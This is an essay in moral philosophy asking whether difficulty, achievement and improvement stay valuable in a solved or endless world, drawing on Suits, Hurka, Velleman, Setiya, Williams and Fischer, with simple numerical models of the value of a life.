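Suits then imagines a Utopia whose inhabitants can get anything they want by thinking of it, and rules out the activities that would lose their point. Nobody has to work. Moral effort has no purpose because there are no wrongs to put right. Scientists have already discovered everything. Suits thinks even art would disappear, because it depends on human troubles. Games remain because players can set their own obstacles. One inhabitant builds houses by carpentry, though he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. Another might work out the answer to a scientific question instead of looking it up. Suits thinks both are playing games, and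 concludes that game-playing is the supreme good.

He rules out activities too quickly. People don't listen to music or sit with a friend to overcome an obstacle, and they could go on doing both in Utopia. But his argument still bears on the puzzle if difficult activity can be worthwhile when nobody needs what it produces, which is only part of his conclusion.

### Whether difficulty is worth anything

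Thomas Hurka defends that weaker claim in his half of *Games and the Good*, a two-part paper with John Tasioulas. He argues partly from what people mean by an achievement. Tying a shoelace isn't one, unless a disability makes it hard, and building a successful business is a greater one than making a single sale. These examples differ mainly in how difficult they are.

Hurka also appeals to Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, an imaginary device that stimulates people's brains to give them any experience they like. A user might believe she was climbing Everest when she wasn't. Hurka thinks such a life lacks a real connection with the world, which involves both knowing what is true and achieving one's aims.

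He uses a simple model to show how achievements might differ in value. A person achieves four small goals as means to two larger ones, which are themselves means to a final goal. Each goal is worth one unit, plus one for every goal that served, directly or indirectly, as a means to it. The small goals are worth 1 each, the larger ones 3 each and the final one 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated goals would be worth only 7. If bad luck prevents the final goal, the total falls to 10, so success matters even when the goal itself is trivial.

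Hurka adds that people who play for love of the game accept its rules because the rules make it difficult. If difficulty is good, these players are doing something good and loving it for what makes it good, and he counts that love as a further good.

The obvious objection is that achievement becomes hollow when people keep the obstacles in place on purpose. Hurka's model seems open to this objection because it adds value for detours. If the person adds a pointless errand as a means to one of the small goals, her total rises from 17 to 21. Hurka allows for giving little value to steps that repeat one another, but an errand can differ from the other steps and still be pointless.

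Suits took this objection seriously too. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the people of Utopia decide that lives spent on games are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than the ones computers supply and that solved problems need solving again, and they finally outlaw the computers.

Whether an obstacle makes an activity hollow depends on what the activity is for, as with studying Portuguese in a solved world. Marathon runners want to run, but a doctor wants her patients to recover. If a button could cure them all and she treated them by hand, she would be playing at medicine, and hiding the button would be much worse. Hurka accepts a version of this point, granting that utopians could follow all the procedures of farming or medicine but would lack the good of actually feeding or curing people who would otherwise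 have gone without.

None of this makes improvement valuable in itself. A chess player can win a hard game without playing better than she did last year, and two fully enhanced players could keep beating each other forever without improving. They would need a game they hadn't fully worked out, since perfect checkers players would draw every time. So achievement could continue after abilities stopped improving. And if Tasioulas is right that the main good in games is play itself, not achievement, even difficulty may matter less than Hurka thinks.

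### The same total in a different order

A more direct test is to keep the total good in a life fixed and change only the order in which it comes. Suppose each quarter of someone's life gets a score from 0 to 10 for how well it goes.

| Life | The four quarters | Total | Second half | Total if later quarters count 1, 2, 3 and 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 20 | 14 | 60 |
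| Worsening | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 20 | 6 | 40 |

J. David Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time*, expects most people to think that the improving life is better. He commits himself only to that judgement's being reasonable, which it couldn't be if the value of a life were simply the sum of its moments. Readers who finish the early chapters of a biography don't think that a happy childhood has already put the subject fifteen years ahead, as it would have if the value of a life were a sum.

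Some of the preference for the improving life may come from memory and hope. A person whose life is getting worse remembers better days and may dread the years ahead, while a person whose life is improving can expect things to get better. But these feelings are part of how well each quarter goes, so the numbers should already include them, and counting them again would make the totals unequal.

The preference may also come from mistakenly comparing only part of each life. Daily Philosophy's *Happy Endings* describes a reply from hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter. They say that people who judge two lives from the middle tend to compare what is still to come. In the table, this leaves out the first half of each life and makes the improving life look more than twice as good, 14 against 6.

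Velleman's own explanation is that an event's value depends partly on its place in the story of a life. He imagines a politician who can have ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties and knows nothing else about his life. Velleman suspects that the politician wouldn't much care which. He would care if the later success ended a long struggle, or if the early one came just before a collapse. It also matters whether a later benefit comes from the struggle. If the politician gave up and won the lottery, he might be just as well off from day to day, but the years of struggle would have been for nothing. Similarly, ten bad years of marriage seem less of a loss if the couple's troubles lead to happiness together than if the happiness comes with someone else.

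If Velleman is right, the value of improvement depends on whether the later good makes sense of what came before, not simply on there being more of it. In *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (2015), Dale Dorsey finds it plausible that an upward slope makes a life better, and then asks what would explain that.

*A new well-being atomism* (2022) instead defends the view that a life's value depends only on the value of each moment in it. Someone who holds this view could say that an election victory after a long struggle is a better moment than one that comes easily. The improving life would then have a higher total, so the two lives in the table would not be equal. The two sides disagree about whether the value of a reward for effort belongs to the moment of victory or to the life as a whole, but both can agree that the reward is worth having.

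Neither account requires a life to improve until it ends. Velleman's example of an upward life goes from a deprived childhood to success in middle age and then a peaceful retirement, so it levels off. The preference for improvement also has limits. A being that spent all four quarters of its life at 8 would have a total of 32 and no improvement, yet few people would trade that life for one that went 2, 4, 6, 8.

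### Activities that don't finish

At 20, John Stuart Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at that instant. He answered no and fell into a depression. In *The Midlife Crisis*, Setiya (2014) uses this episode to examine people who succeed at worthwhile things and still find their lives empty.

Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, first considers the explanation that Mill's life felt empty because it consisted only of removing evils. Mill recovered with the help of Wordsworth's poems, in which he found a joy that had nothing to do with struggle and would remain once the greater evils were gone. But Setiya thinks this explanation is incomplete, because the same emptiness can affect a scientist who values discovery for its own sake. Each problem is behind her as soon as she solves it, and she moves on to another. A final theory wouldn't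 help, because it would leave her with nothing to do. Living forever wouldn't help either, if it only meant a longer series of projects.

His diagnosis depends on a distinction between *telic* and *atelic* activities, which he also explains in *How Schopenhauer’s Thought Can Illuminate a Midlife Crisis*. Telic activities (from the Greek word for a goal or end) aim at a state that completes them, such as being married or having earned a raise. Atelic activities, such as listening to music or spending time with friends, have no such state, so people can stop doing them but can't complete them.

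Aristotle made a similar distinction between activities that end when they succeed and activities that can continue, and Hurka describes a grammatical test for it. If someone has driven to Toronto, she is no longer driving there, but if she has contemplated something, she may still be contemplating it.

People can work on a project and spend time with friends on the same occasion. *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis* quotes Setiya's advice to pursue a shared project in order to spend time with friends, instead of spending time with them in order to finish it.

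| Activity | When it is complete | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Curing a disease | when nobody has it | nothing to cure |
| Learning a piano piece | when she can play it | playing it |
| Winning a chess match | when she wins | another match |
| Walking with a friend | never | more walks |

Improving an ability is a project that ends if the ability has a limit people can reach. If there is no limit, they can go on improving forever, though they may still experience this as a series of finished projects, each of which leaves them asking what comes next. Someone who values practising the piano will be better protected against the end of improvement than someone who values only getting better at it.

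The distinction weakens Leibniz's claim that there would be no scope for action without something better to aim at, because a person can act for the sake of what she is already doing. But it doesn't show that a life of such activities would stay interesting for thousands of years.

### Williams and the endless life

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that no life could stay worth living forever. In "The Makropulos Case", he discusses Elina Makropulos, a character from a play by Karel Čapek, who has taken an elixir of life. She is 342 years old but stopped aging at 42. Everything bores her, and she finally refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

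*Morality and the Human Condition* (2020) sets out two claims that Williams defends. One is that death is normally bad for the person who dies. People have what he calls *categorical desires*, desires that don't depend on assuming one will be alive. A woman may want food only if she is going to live, but wanting to finish her novel gives her a reason to live. Death is bad because it frustrates such desires.

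The other claim is that an endless life would be intolerable. Williams reasons that an immortal person either keeps the same character or changes it:

- If her character stays the same, everything that could matter to someone like her will eventually have happened. Her categorical desires run out, and she becomes bored as Elina did.
- If her character keeps changing, new desires can replace the old ones. But the person she becomes may care about nothing that she cares about now, so she has no reason to look forward to that life.

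Many replies deny that desires must run out. *Kierkegaard on the Desirability of Immortality* (2024) points out that Williams assumes people need novelty to avoid boredom, whereas people can enjoy repeated experiences. John Martin Fischer distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves from repeatable ones. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove that she can has no reason to climb it again, but after a good meal she can still want another one next month.

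Suppose a woman has 1,000 favourite experiences, and each becomes fresh again after 30 years. She can have one about every eleven days forever. But if each repetition gives only 90% of the pleasure of the time before, then after 22 repetitions, or 660 years, each experience gives her less than a tenth of its original pleasure. Fischer's reply therefore works only if some pleasures recover more or less completely. Many people's experience of food and friendship suggests that some do, but that evidence covers only a human lifetime.

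Williams's other alternative, in which the person changes, also looks less threatening than he makes it. A child of six would hardly recognise the concerns of the woman she becomes at sixty, but the change is gradual, and at every stage she has reason to care about the next few years. Someone who lived forever may likewise not need a reason today to care about the year 5000. This standard is weaker than Williams's, which requires her present aims to give her a reason to want eternity.

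A fully enhanced person might remove her capacity for boredom. Williams anticipated something like this when he remarked that someone who isn't bored may not be noticing or reflecting enough. If she had exhausted a subject, switching off her boredom would hide the problem. But if she was bored because she had stopped noticing things, paying closer attention would cure it. So the argument suggests that some endless lives may become tedious, but it doesn't show that all of them must.

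### Saving improvements for later

Someone who valued progress might have to hold it back to have any left at the end. Suppose she could go straight to a level of 8 and stay there for four centuries, which totals 32. If she rationed the improvement and lived at 5, 6, 7 and 8 instead, the total would be 26. Rationing still gives the lower total if later centuries count more heavily, as in the earlier table: 70, compared with 80. No weighting of that kind could favour rationing, because it leaves her worse off for three centuries and no better off in the fourth.

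The loss could be justified only if the pattern of improvement were valuable in itself, and Velleman's explanation gives little reason to think it is here. He doubts that postponing a good makes it worth more. The politician's late success matters because it rewards a struggle. If a woman locked her own wages in a drawer for ten years, taking them out would not make them that kind of reward.

Rationing makes more sense for things she can discover only once, like the mysteries that Bostrom thinks people might save for special occasions. Saving them is a choice about when to use a limited supply, but delaying a cure for a painful disease adds a year of pain for every year of delay. Setiya remarks that it would be insane to foster suffering and injustice so that people had something to reform.

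For a species, the case for waiting is weaker still. If four generations live at levels 2, 4, 6 and 8, nobody's life improves within their own lifetime. The first generation lives at 2 throughout and doesn't share in the reward that is supposed to make sense of its hardship. Leibniz wrote that the most perfect state must not come about all at once, since no further change would follow. Applying this as a policy would mean asking some people to live worse so that others could take part in progress.

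### What could take the place of progress

Variety, like that of Bostrom's living kaleidoscope, can prevent the stupor Leibniz feared even if nothing gets better. For example, a walk along a different river need not be better than the last walk.

Only some kinds of care for others could continue if there were nothing left to improve. G. E. Moore noticed that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain, because it would contain no pain, and the same is true of rescue and forgiveness. But Leibniz defines love as taking pleasure in the perfections and happiness of the person one loves. This kind of love doesn't need the other person to lack anything, so it could continue between two people who had nothing left to improve, and they would have more to take pleasure in than we do.

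Appreciation has the same advantage. A reader can understand a poem completely and still want to read it again. Mill wrote that the joy he found in Wordsworth would become richer with every improvement in people's condition. If so, it would be richest once those improvements were complete.

None of these gives Setiya's scientist what she wants most, because she values finding things out more than knowing them. Once her civilization had nothing left to find, she could teach or admire the final theory, but not discover it. She could save a few problems for herself, as the Utopians do, or come to care about something else. If she did neither, the end of discovery would be a loss to her, even in a world better than ours in every other way.
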